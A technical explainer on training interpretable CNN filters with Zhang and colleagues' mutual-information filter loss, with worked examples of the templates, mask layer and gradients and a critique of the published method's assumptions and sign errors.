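# Training convolutional filters to respond to one object part or stay inactive

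## What does a convolutional filter respond to, and why is it hard to name?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes images through a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters. A filter is a small set of numbers, called weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes how well the input at each position matches the weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. This can produce an accurate image classifier, but no one designed its inner workings, and they are hard to interpret.

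Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed adding a term called the filter loss to the training loss. It rewards a filter near the network's output for responding to one part of one kind of object and staying inactive on everything else. They called a network trained this way an "interpretable CNN."

### From weights to a feature map

Take an example from an online textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*. The input is a 3 × 3 grid with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8. The filter is a 2 × 2 grid with the rows 0 1 and 2 3. Lay the filter over the top left corner of the input, multiply each weight by the number beneath it, and add up the products:

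0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19

The same sum gives 25 one step to the right, and 37 and 43 at the two positions below. These four numbers, arranged in a 2 × 2 grid, are the filter's feature map. The map is smaller than the input because the filter fits in only four places. Networks often surround the input with a border of zeros so that the two sizes match.

The weights 0 to 3 pick out nothing of interest, but another filter in the same chapter detects edges. It is one row high and has the weights 1 and −1. When it slides along the row of pixels 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, where 1 is white and 0 is black, it outputs 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The output is 1 at the edge from white to black, −1 at the edge from black to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels are the same colour. The filter is easy to name as a vertical edge detector, because every output is 0 when the whole image is turned on its side.

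Most CNNs then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The output becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, so the filter now responds to only one of the two kinds of edge. The resulting numbers are the filter's activations, and a filter "fires" where its activation is well above zero. Zhang and colleagues use the feature map after this step, which is an n × n grid with no negative entries.

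A filter in a real network takes more than one grid as input. A colour photograph arrives as three grids, and every later layer receives one feature map from each filter in the layer before. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that the filter has a separate slice of weights for each incoming map, and that the layer adds the results of all the slices together. The filters that Zhang and colleagues train have the shape 3 × 3 × M, where M is the number of incoming maps. This makes filters in later layers harder to name. The weights of a first-layer filter can be viewed as a small picture of an edge, but the weights of a filter ten layers up apply to the outputs of M other filters, so nobody can interpret them without knowing what those other filters respond to.

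### Why filters higher up respond to larger things

The receptive field of a number in a feature map is the region of the input that can affect it. In the 3 × 3 example the value 19 depends on four inputs. Put a second 2 × 2 filter on top of the 2 × 2 feature map, and its single output depends on all nine. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for any plain stack of layers. Along one side of the image the receptive field measures

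r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

where k is the width of a layer's filters and s is its stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers of filters three wide, all with a stride of 1, give a receptive field of 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 the figure rises to 11, since every step in the later layers now covers twice the distance in the image. Complete networks reach much further. The same authors computed 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, two of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues modified. The pixels do not all count equally, because those near the centre of the field reach the output by more paths and so carry more weight.

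A wide receptive field allows a filter to respond to something large, but doesn't guarantee that it will. To see what filters respond to, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected the nine strongest activations of a feature map back to the pixels behind them. The second layer of their network responded to corners and other combinations of edge and colour, and the third to textures. The fourth layer was more specific to particular classes, with filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth responded to entire objects in varying poses. Zhang and colleagues rely on roughly this division, expecting simple textures in low convolutional layers and object parts in high ones, and they apply their loss only to the high ones.

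Zeiler and Fergus also found a fifth-layer filter that a person could misname. The nine image patches that most activated it seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background, not to any of the objects in front.

### Filters that respond to several things

The grass filter had a single meaning that was hard to spot, but other filters have no single meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a filter in an ordinary CNN that fires for both a cat's head and its leg. When such a filter fires on a new photograph, its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is there. Someone who traces the network's answer back to this filter also can't tell whether the network relied on the head.

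Researchers call a filter polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated patterns. (Much of the literature uses the words "neuron", "unit" or "channel", which for a convolutional layer usually mean a filter.) *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) separates polysemantic neurons from "multifaceted" ones, which respond to many types of feature that need not be unrelated. By that standard, the cat filter is a mild case of polysemanticity. Someone could defend naming it "cat" and treating the head and the leg as two facets of one idea. Zhang and colleagues still count it as a mixture because they want an explanation in terms of parts.

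Much worse cases occur in practice. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a filter in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that fires strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A filter that matters for two classes may be responding to something they share, as two breeds of dog do. To tell a real mixture from a shared pattern, they measured how much each filter in the layer below contributes to the filter in question for each class. They then compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no overlap. For clocks and cauliflowers it was 0.47, just under their chosen cut-off of 0.5, so the filter's responses to the two classes come largely from different filters in the layer below.

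Why would training produce a filter like that? There are two usual explanations, and Hesse and colleagues give both.

One reason a filter is hard to name is that a layer may have too few filters. If it has more patterns to encode than filters, some filters must encode more than one pattern. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced it in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, where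 one feature looks like a faint trace of another. Interference matters less when features seldom occur together, as with clocks and cauliflowers in photographs. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The other explanation applies even when there are enough filters for every concept. A network may encode a concept as a combination of activations across several filters, and these combinations need not line up with single filters. Suppose that two filters encode two concepts, and that before the ReLU a head produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) and a leg produces (−0.6, 0.8). The two directions are at right angles, so the next layer can separate head from leg perfectly, yet the second filter fires for both. Elhage and colleagues point out that the ReLU acts on each filter separately, which encourages alignment between concepts and individual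 filters but does not guarantee it.

Chance may also play a part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with more neurons than they need. In these networks, the random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and training can leave them there. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

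The reason filters mix patterns matters for any attempt to train the mixtures away. If filters are scarce, restricting each one to a single part leaves some patterns without a filter, and the network should lose accuracy. If the patterns are only misaligned, or ended up on the same filter by chance, training might separate them with little loss of accuracy. A list of polysemantic filters isn't enough to tell which explanation applies to a given network.

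### Explaining a finished network, or training a different one

When a filter responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, a researcher can try to describe the mixture or change the training so that fewer mixtures arise. Yu Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call these passive and active methods in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. (Yu Zhang is not the Quanshi Zhang who developed the filter loss.) A passive method interprets a network that is already trained. Most existing methods are passive, including Zeiler and Fergus's projections and Network Dissection, which compares filters with labelled images. An active method changes the architecture or the training process, most commonly by adding a term to the loss.

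The survey classes the filter loss as an active method and describes it as a term that makes filters in high layers either produce consistent activation maps or stay inactive. It is the only active method in the survey's table aimed at the meaning of hidden neurons. The others push a network towards decision rules, sensible credit for its input features, or comparison with stored examples.

A passive method describes existing filters, so if a filter has no single meaning, the most accurate description will be a list. Researchers can also see meaning where there is none. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a language model and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for real neurons. An active method, if it works, avoids filters with no single meaning, but it produces a new network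 whose readable filters don't explain the classifier that somebody had already trained and wanted to understand.

### Entropy and mutual information

Zhang and colleagues define the filter loss using mutual information, then analyse it in terms of entropy. Both come from information theory, and a small example can show what they measure.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one learns it. For a variable X whose values x have the probabilities p(x), it is

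H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and with the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, and odds of 80 to 20 give 0.72. A certain outcome gives 0. The same measure works for places. If a filter's strongest activation is equally likely to fall on any of four positions, its location has an entropy of 2 bits, and if it always falls on the same one, the entropy is 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

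MI(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. Imagine 100 photographs, half of them with a cat, and a filter that either fires or stays silent on each:

| | Filter fires | Filter silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
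| Cat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No cat | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before we check the filter, the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a cat is 1 bit. The probability of a cat is 80% if the filter fires and 20% if it doesn't, and either way 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The second form of the formula gives the same result, since the two cells with 40 photographs contribute 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.54, the two cells with 10 contribute 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.26, and the sum is 0.28. A filter that fired on all 50 cats and nothing else would reach the full 1 bit, while one that fired on 25 photographs of each kind would score 0, however strongly it fired.

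Mutual information does not show the direction of a relationship. A filter that fired on every photograph without a cat, and on none with one, would also score 1 bit, although nobody would call it a cat detector. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a set of templates as the second variable, instead of the label "cat" or "no cat". Each template is a picture of an ideal feature map.

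## What does the loss reward and punish in a filter?

A filter that responded only to cats' heads would produce one compact peak at the head's position for a photograph of a cat, and all zeros for a photograph of a bus. Zhang and colleagues defined templates for both outcomes. An n × n feature map has n² positive templates, one for each possible peak position, and one negative template for images without the part. The filter loss is low when each of a filter's feature maps clearly fits one template and different maps fit different templates.

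### The templates

A positive template is an n × n grid whose entries depend only on their distance from its peak:

t = τ · max(1 − β·d/n, −1)

Here d is the L1 distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the peak. The constant τ sets the overall size of the entries, and β sets how steeply they fall. Every entry in the negative template is −τ. Straight-line distance, which gives a round peak, also works, but Zhang and colleagues chose the L1 distance because it is faster to compute.

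With n = 3, β = 4 and, for simplicity, τ = 1, a template's entry is 1 at the peak and −1/3 one step away. Two steps away, the formula gives −5/3, which the maximum raises to −1. The template for a peak in the centre has rows (−1, −1/3, −1), (−1/3, 1, −1/3) and (−1, −1/3, −1). For a peak in the top left corner, the rows are (1, −1/3, −1), (−1/3, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1).

The entries go below zero so that the score drops when the filter also fires far from the peak. If they fell only to zero, that extra activation would not affect the score. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the method, gives this explanation.

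### Scoring a feature map

To score a feature map against a template, multiply each activation by the template entry at the same position and add up the products, Σ x·t. (The papers write this as the trace of a matrix product, tr(x·T). Strictly, a trace would pair each activation with the entry mirrored across the diagonal, but the conference version spells out the sum with matching positions.) Three maps show what the score favours:

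| Feature map | Best positive template | Score with it | Score with the negative template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak of 5 in the centre | Centre | 5 | −5 |
| Peaks of 5 in the top left and bottom right corners | Either of those corners | 0 | −10 |
| All zeros | All equal | 0 | 0 |

The map with one peak fits the centre template well. With two peaks, whichever corner template we choose, one peak adds 5 and the other subtracts 5, so the map does no better than a blank one. The blank map scores 0 with every template, so we have to compare it with other maps to see that it belongs with the negative template.

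### From scores to the loss

Zhang and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities:

p(x|T) = exp(Σ x·t) / Z_T

The exponential makes every score positive, and Z_T sums these exponentials over the feature maps that the filter produces on the training images, not over all possible feature maps. So p(x|T) is this image's share of the total fit between the training images and template T, and it depends on what the filter does on all the other images.

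Suppose the three maps above are the whole training set. For the centre template the exponentials are e⁵ ≈ 148 for the single peak, e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005 for the two peaks and e⁰ = 1 for the blank map. Dividing by their sum gives the first row of this table:

| Template | One peak | Two peaks | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Top left corner | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Negative | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.3% |

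The blank map now dominates the negative template because the other two maps score below zero with it. In the top left corner, the map with two peaks only ties with the blank map, even though it has a peak there.

The loss also needs a prior for each template, meaning the probability it has before anyone looks at a feature map. Zhang and colleagues give each positive template the prior α/n² and the negative template 1 − α, where α is a constant. Then

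Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [ p(x|T) / p(x) ]

where X stands for the filter's feature maps, T for the templates, and p(x) = Σ_T p(T) p(x|T) is the average share that an image has across all templates. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, and the aim is to raise the mutual information. The journal version writes the same loss with part locations in place of templates. Its list of locations includes a dummy one for images where the part is absent.

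With ten equally likely templates, the mutual information in the three-map example is 0.60 bits. Deleting one of the two corner peaks, so that the second map also has a single peak, raises the mutual information to 0.74 bits and lowers the loss by the same amount.

A filter has the worst possible loss if it stays inactive on every image. All its maps are then blank, so every image has the same share of every template, the logarithms are all zero, and the mutual information is zero, which is the lowest value it can take. The same happens if the filter produces an identical peak in the same place on every image.

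This is an unusual use of mutual information because the probabilities come from a formula applied to the activations. In the earlier example with 100 photographs, they came from counting how often the filter fired on cats. Here, even p(x) comes from the formula, so although each of the three images makes up a third of the training set, p(x) is 73% for the blank map, 17% for the single peak and 10% for the two peaks.

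### The published settings

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) used the same loss in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, where they trained a second network to explain a first one. They give 6 to 14 as the usual range for n. The settings in the conference paper are β = 4, τ = 0.5/n² and α = n²/(1 + n²). (The journal version starts from about the same β but updates it during training.)

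For n = 14, τ is 0.5/196 ≈ 0.00255. In units of τ, the entries of a positive template are 1 at the peak and 5/7, 3/7 and 1/7 at one, two and three steps away. They turn negative at four steps (−1/7) and reach −1 at seven. The positive area is a diamond of 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 25 units out of 196, or fewer if the peak is near the border. The diamond covers only about an eighth of the map, but a "compact" peak can still span seven columns, half the width of the image. Zhang and colleagues use the same shapes in the mask layer, which removes activation outside the diamond as the network processes an image.

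Setting α = 196/197 gives each of the 196 positive templates a prior of α/196 = 1/197, the same as the negative template's prior of 1 − α.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The formula is easier to interpret when we rewrite it with entropies. Since MI(X; T) = H(T) − H(T|X), we have

Loss = −H(T) + H(T|X)

The first term is constant because the priors are fixed, so training can lower only H(T|X). For 197 equally likely templates, H(T) is log₂ 197 = 7.62 bits, which is also the most mutual information the filter could reach.

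We can find the template for a given map in two steps. Is it positive or negative? And if it is positive, where is the peak? Let T⁺ stand for the whole set of positive templates, and T′ for the two-way choice between T⁺ and the negative template. The probability of a particular positive template is then the probability of T⁺ multiplied by the probability of that position within T⁺. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the entropy splits into two parts:

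H(T|x) = H(T′|x) + p(T⁺|x) · H(T⁺|x)

Averaging over the feature maps gives the form in which Zhang and colleagues present it:

Loss = −H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) · H(T⁺|X = x)

The middle term is the inter-category entropy. It is close to zero when every map clearly fits either a positive template or the negative one. A faint, spread-out activation that fits both about equally adds as much as 1 bit. The term is meant to make the filter respond to its own category and stay inactive on all others.

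The last term is the spatial entropy, which measures uncertainty about where the peak is. It is zero for a map that fits only one position, 1 bit for a map that fits two opposite corners equally well, and 7.61 bits for one that fits all 196 positions equally. The loss weights this entropy by p(T⁺, x), so uncertainty about the location counts only to the extent that the part seems to be present.

The loss depends only on the feature maps and uses no category labels, even though one of these terms has "category" in its name. The ResNet-50 filter that fires for digital clocks and cauliflowers could satisfy the exact formula if it produced one clean peak on each and nothing on other images. Zhang and colleagues use labels only when they simplify the gradient for training. They assign each filter a target category and use the negative template for every image outside that category.

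### Does a repeated pattern have to be a texture?

The templates reward a single peak, but Zhang and colleagues want a filter that represents a part. They connect the two by assuming that shapes that recur across different regions of an object are more likely to be low-level textures, such as colours and edges, than parts. A cat has one head, so a head filter should fire once. A fur filter would fire all over the body, and the loss would penalize every peak after the first.

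Eyes are an obvious difficulty, since they are parts and most animals show two. Zhang and colleagues reply that the left and right eyes are different parts because their surroundings are mirror images. One filter could learn the eye with the nose to its right, and another the eye with the nose to its left. The receptive fields in high layers are wide enough to make this possible.

Whether the loss pushes a filter to make that distinction depends on how far apart the eyes are. Suppose a filter responds equally strongly to both eyes on a 14 × 14 map. If the eyes are seven or more units apart, as in an extreme close-up, the second cancels the first, just like the two corner peaks. If they are three units apart, about a fifth of the picture's width, the second eye has a weight of +1/7 and raises the score. The exact loss still reflects some uncertainty about position, because the templates centred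 on either eye and on the two units between them all fit equally well. But the simplified gradient uses only the template centred on the strongest activation. The second eye lies inside that template's positive area, so the gradient does not push the filter to suppress its response there.

The published results don't establish whether the filters distinguish the left eye from the right. For the journal version, Zhang and colleagues hand-labelled filters in networks that each recognised one kind of animal. They labelled 55.8% of the filters in the cat network and 30.8% in the cow network as "eye", but didn't record which eye.

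A zebra's stripes should be an easier case, because they are a texture that repeats all over the body. Zebras are also among the animals on which Zhang and colleagues trained their networks. Imagine a filter that fires with equal strength on every unit of a striped body, again on a 14 × 14 map. Here is how the body's size changes the best score, compared with a lone peak of the same height:

| Size of the striped area | Best score, with a lone peak as 1 |
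|---|---|
| 7 × 5 units | 5.9 |
| 9 × 5 units | 1.0 |
| 11 × 5 units | −6.7 |

On the largest zebra, the stripes fit every positive template worse than a blank map does, as the assumption requires. On the smallest, they score almost six times as high as a single peak, because most of the body fits inside the diamond. Whether the loss rewards or punishes stripes therefore depends on how much of the picture they fill. Zhang and colleagues crop the animals to their bounding boxes, which makes most zebras large and should help prevent stripe filters. Cropping also makes large parts a problem, because a filter that fired evenly over a horse's whole torso would get the same score as one that fired over an equal area of stripes.

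The templates measure the extent of the activation, which is only a rough guide to whether the pattern is a part. They can also fail on a real part when the photograph contains two cats, and so two heads. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the loss assumes one object per image. They also write that the interpretable CNN is not suited to textures, which is a serious limitation for zebras because the stripes are probably the best evidence of what the animal is.

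### What the formula leaves open

The loss doesn't specify which part a filter should respond to, so any part name comes from a person who looks at the filter after training. A filter that peaks once per image on the joint between the torso and the tail satisfies the loss as well as a head filter does. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues write that without annotations "there is no mechanism to assign explicit semantic meanings" to filters during training.

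A more serious gap is that the loss never compares the image content under a filter's peaks. It depends only on where the filter fires and how strongly. If a filter peaked on the head in half of the cat photographs and on the tail in the other half, with a single peak in each photograph, every feature map would still fit one template well. Zhang and colleagues (2018) write that high mutual information indicates a high probability that the filter represents the same part across images, but the formula alone doesn't support that.

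The loss should indirectly encourage some consistency. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so if it responds to both heads and legs, it will usually respond in two places on a photograph that shows both, and the loss will punish the second peak. This helps separate parts that often appear together, but not parts that seldom do, such as a face seen from the front and a tail seen from behind. For those, consistency has to come from the classification task or from the limit on how many patterns one set of weights can match. The clocks and cauliflowers show that this limit is a weak guarantee.

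The priors also match the training data poorly. On a 14 × 14 map, the prior for an absent part is 1/197, or about 0.5%, but in a network that classifies six equally common animals, a filter's target category is missing from five images out of six. A low prior has a visible effect even in the three-map example, where the negative template's prior is 10%. The formula gives the blank map only a 14% probability of belonging to the negative template. The rest goes to positive templates, because for most positions no other image has a peak there and the blank map is the best match available.

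The 196 positions have equal priors too, as if a part were equally likely to appear anywhere, but in photographs of animals some positions are more likely than others, especially after cropping. Suppose a filter produces the same central peak on every cat and a blank map on everything else. It detects cats perfectly, yet its mutual information can't exceed 1 bit of the possible 7.62, because it produces only two different maps. A filter could get near the maximum only if its peaks were spread over the whole grid. Zhang and colleagues note in the journal version that annotations of the part would make the probability of each location simple to compute. Without annotations, they use a constant.

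The fit also grows with the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in the three-map example raises the mutual information from 0.60 to 0.67 bits, even though the filter fires in the same places. Size matters a lot at the published setting because τ is so small. A lone peak of 100 on a 14 × 14 map scores only 0.26, so it fits 1.3 times better than a blank map. To reach the score of 5 from the example, the peak would have to be 1,960.

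A network could therefore lower the loss without making a filter more selective. Multiplying the filter's weights and bias by ten, and dividing the weights that the next layer applies to its output by ten, leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but makes the scores that enter the loss ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues found larger activations on the target category in every network they trained with the loss, although larger activations can also mean that the filter has become more selective.

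The conference and journal versions both omit the minus sign from the spatial entropy, printing it as Σ p log p instead of −Σ p log p. Implementing the formula as printed would reward a filter for spreading its activation as widely as possible. The text beside the formula describes the aim as low entropy, and the derivation in the journal version's appendix works only with the minus sign.

The other missing sign is in the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in one activation. With Z_T held constant, the appendix derivation comes to

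∂Loss/∂x_ij = −Σ_T p(T) · t_ij · p(x|T) · log [ p(x|T) / p(x) ]

where x_ij is the activation at row i and column j, and t_ij is the template entry there. Training moves each activation in the direction that lowers the loss. When a map fits a template better than it fits the average template, the logarithm is positive, so the minus sign makes training raise the activation near the template's peak and lower it elsewhere. The main text prints the formula without the minus sign, and a network trained that way would flatten the very peaks that the loss should sharpen.

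## How is a network trained with the loss?

Zhang and colleagues train the whole network in one run, on images that have category labels but no part labels. Each training step takes a batch of images through the following stages:

1. Compute the feature maps of the first interpretable layer and apply the ReLU.
2. Find each map's highest unit, meaning the grid position with the strongest activation.
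3. Multiply the map, entry by entry, by the positive template centred on that unit, and set negative results to zero.
4. Pass the result to the second interpretable layer, repeat the first three stages there, and let the remaining layers classify the image.
5. Work backwards from the classification loss to find how a small change in each activation would affect it. This is the task gradient.
6. Choose one template for each filter and image, and use it to compute the gradient of the filter loss.
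7. Add the two gradients, carry the sum down to the lower layers, and adjust the weights.

Stages 2 and 3 make up the mask layer. They need no labels, so they also run when the trained network classifies a new photograph.

### The mask layer

The mask layer computes

x_masked = max(x ∘ T, 0)

where x is the feature map, T is the positive template centred on its highest unit, and ∘ multiplies entries at the same position. Take a 14 × 14 map of a cat photograph with three activations in one row: 10 on the head, 7 on the next unit, and 6 on a leg eight steps from the head. In units of τ, the template's entries at those positions are 1, 5/7 and −1. The products are 10, 5 and −6, and the last one becomes 0. (Taken literally, the formula also multiplies everything by τ, about 0.0026 here. Later layers can make up for that with larger weights.)

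The filter still responds to the leg, but the mask keeps that response from affecting the network's output, so the response gets no gradient from the task loss. The filter loss applies to the feature map before masking, so its gradient reaches the response and can train the filter to stop responding to the leg.

The mask also doesn't guarantee that a filter responds to the same part in every photograph. If the leg's activation is 11 in the next photograph, the mask keeps that activation and removes the head's.

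ada-shen (2020) published code for the method in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, that locates the peak differently. It centres the mask on the average position of all the activation in the map, weighted by strength. If the head is in column 3 of the example and the leg in column 11, that average falls in column 5, and the head's activation drops from 10 to about 4. With two equally strong peaks in opposite corners, the mask would land between them and delete both. A filter with one compact peak gets almost the same mask either way, so the difference matters most early in training, before the filters have become selective.

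### Why the mask never uses the negative template

When the input is a photograph of a bus, a cat filter's map should match the negative template, but the mask layer still applies a positive template. If the filter activates weakly on a wheel, the mask keeps the activation around the wheel and passes it to the next layer.

Using the negative template as a mask would multiply every activation by a negative number and so blank the whole map. Choosing it would also require knowing that the photograph doesn't show a cat, which is what the network is meant to determine. The label could provide this information during training, but a new photograph has no label. Zhang and colleagues also considered using activation strength to choose the template. They write that a filter usually activates much more strongly on its own category, but that the difference isn't reliable enough to classify the image.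 They therefore use only positive templates as masks, in both training and testing.

If labels were used to blank filters only during training, the later layers would learn from cat filters that were inactive on every bus image, then receive stray activations from those filters when the network was in use. In the published design, a filter is inactive on other categories only if its own weights make it so.

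### How a filter gets its category

The filter loss treats images of a filter's target category differently from other images, so each filter needs a target category. Zhang and colleagues add up the activations in the filter's map for each image, average these totals over the images of each category, and pick the category with the highest average. A filter whose totals average 40 on cat images, 25 on dog images and 5 on horse images is assigned to cats.

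This rule probably reinforces itself. Once the filter is assigned to cats, the loss pushes its activations on dogs down, which widens the gap between the two averages. A small preference at the start of training could decide which category the filter represents. The rule does not ensure that each category gets the same number of filters.

Adding up the whole map also favours patterns that cover a large area. Suppose a filter has a single peak of 10 on cats and a faint activation of 1 on each of thirty units of grass behind cows. The totals are 10 and 30, so the filter is assigned to cows, even though its clearest response is to cats. ada-shen's code compares the highest activation in each map and would assign it to cats. The code keeps a running average for each category, in which each new batch counts for 10%.

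Assigning each filter a single target category makes sense only if categories don't share parts. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption, giving the example that dogs' eyes and cats' eyes have different surroundings. If a filter responds to both kinds of eye, the loss penalizes one of the two responses, even though the filter might reasonably be called an eye detector. The conference version leaves filters for parts shared by several categories to future work.

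### The simplified gradient

The exact gradient of the filter loss has one term for each template, or 197 terms on a 14 × 14 map. Zhang and colleagues keep just one:

∂Loss/∂x_ij ≈ −p(T̂) · t̂_ij · p(x|T̂) · log [ p(x|T̂) / p(x) ]

with the minus sign that their derivation requires. T̂ is the template that they assign to the image, and t̂_ij is one of its entries. For an image of the target category, T̂ is the positive template centred on the map's highest unit, the same one that the mask layer uses. For any other image it is the negative template.

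When the logarithm is positive, training strengthens the response to the head on the cat photograph and weakens the response to the leg. On the bus photograph, training lowers all the activations by the same amount because the entries of the negative template are all equal.

Zhang and colleagues justify dropping the other 196 terms by arguing that, after the first stage of training, the exponential exp(Σ x·t) is far larger for the assigned template than for any other. This is doubtful at the published settings. For a peak of 100 confined to one unit, the exponential is 1.29 with the template centred on the peak, 1.20 with a template centred one step away, and 0.77 with the negative template. The peak would have to reach about 3,160 for the exponential to be ten times larger with the right template than with its neighbour. In six networks trained with the loss, Zhang and colleagues found average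 peaks of between 6 and 949 on the target category. A peak that spreads over several units doesn't need to be so high, so the network with the average of 949 may have met the condition, but the other five, all below 110, probably didn't.

The journal version gives a second reason, that the assigned template has a much higher prior than the others. But the paper's settings give all the templates the same prior.

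The single term is better seen as a change to the method than as a close approximation because, unlike the exact loss, it depends on category labels. If a filter responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, one of the two classes gets the negative template.

### Keeping Z_T and p(x) manageable

Each weight update changes the maps that go into Z_T, so computing Z_T exactly would mean running the whole training set through the network at every step. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from a subset of the maps and update the estimate as the network processes more images. They treat Z_T as a constant when computing the gradient, because a single map has little effect on a sum over so many.

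The method approximates p(x) similarly, replacing the image's own fit to each template with the average fit over all images. If Z_T is the sum over N maps, the average of exp(Σ x·t)/Z_T over those maps is exactly 1/N, so p(x) is 1/N for every image. The ratio inside the logarithm then compares this map's fit with the average fit.

If a map fits its assigned template worse than average, the logarithm is negative and the gradient pushes every activation the wrong way. In the earlier example of three maps, with one peak, two peaks and none, suppose the map with one peak comes from a cat filter applied to an image of a bus. Its share of the negative template is 0.7%, against an average of 33%, so the logarithm is negative and training raises the activation that the negative template was supposed to suppress. The exact loss would also raise the activation, because that loss rewards only clean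 peaks. The push is weak because the formula also multiplies it by the 0.7%.

ada-shen's code adds 1 to the logarithm, so the push reverses only when a map's fit is below about 37% of the average. That should be rare with the small scores that the published τ produces, although this code uses a scale four times as large.

### Adding the two gradients

The total gradient for one activation is the task gradient plus λ times the filter-loss gradient. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the average height of a map's peak, so λ is 0.0005 if the peaks average 100. This scaling keeps the filter loss's contribution roughly in proportion to the activations it changes.

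The layers below the interpretable ones have no filter loss of their own, but they receive the combined gradient. If a cat filter fires on legs because of what a lower filter detects, training can adjust the lower filter as well.

### The networks and their starting weights

Zhang and colleagues modified four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They left out residual networks, whose skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one map. In each network they applied the filter loss and the mask to the top convolutional layer, then added a second interpretable layer above it. The new layer has 512 filters in the three VGG networks and 256 in AlexNet. Each filter covers 3 × 3 units, and in VGG-16 the new filters add about 2.4 million weights.

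The new layer starts from random weights, as do the fully connected layers above it, which combine all the activations into an answer. The other convolutional layers start from a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Training then adjusts (fine-tunes) every layer. Of the two interpretable layers, only the new one is therefore shaped by the loss from the start. In the original top convolutional layer, the loss has to reshape filters that already respond to something, possibly to several things.

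The ordinary networks used for comparison also started with weights pretrained on ImageNet in their convolutional layers and random weights in their fully connected layers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same images.

### Two classification tasks

In the simpler task, a network has to tell one kind of animal from everything else. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 37 animal categories, with images of that animal as positive examples and images of other categories as negative ones. Thirty categories came from the ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset, six from the Pascal VOC Part dataset, and one, birds, from CUB200-2011, which has 11,800 photographs of 200 species. All three datasets have annotations of body parts, but Zhang and colleagues used these only to evaluate the filters after training.

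The paper mentions cropping only for the positive images. If the negative images were whole photographs, the classifier could also have used the size of the object in the frame to tell the two sets apart.

In this task, filters have only one animal to specialise in, so ada-shen's code assigns every filter to that animal. The filters can differ only in which part of it they respond to.

The other task is to distinguish several animals with one network, either the six from Pascal VOC or the thirty from ILSVRC. The filters have to be divided among the categories, so the rule for assigning them matters. Zhang and colleagues tried two classification losses. The softmax loss uses probabilities that add up to 1 across the categories, so raising one lowers the others. The logistic loss treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so one image could count as both a cat and a dog.

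### What changed in the journal version

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues make λ shrink as training proceeds. They still multiply it by the average peak, but also divide it by the epoch number, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. If the peaks stay the same height, the filter loss has a tenth as much weight in the tenth epoch as in the first, so the classification task increasingly dominates.

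Training also updates β, the steepness of the templates, but the paper doesn't explain how. ada-shen's code measures how widely each filter's activation spreads around its centre, and gives steeper templates to filters with a narrow spread. On a 14 × 14 map, the area that the mask keeps first reaches three steps from the centre, and can shrink to two or grow to four.

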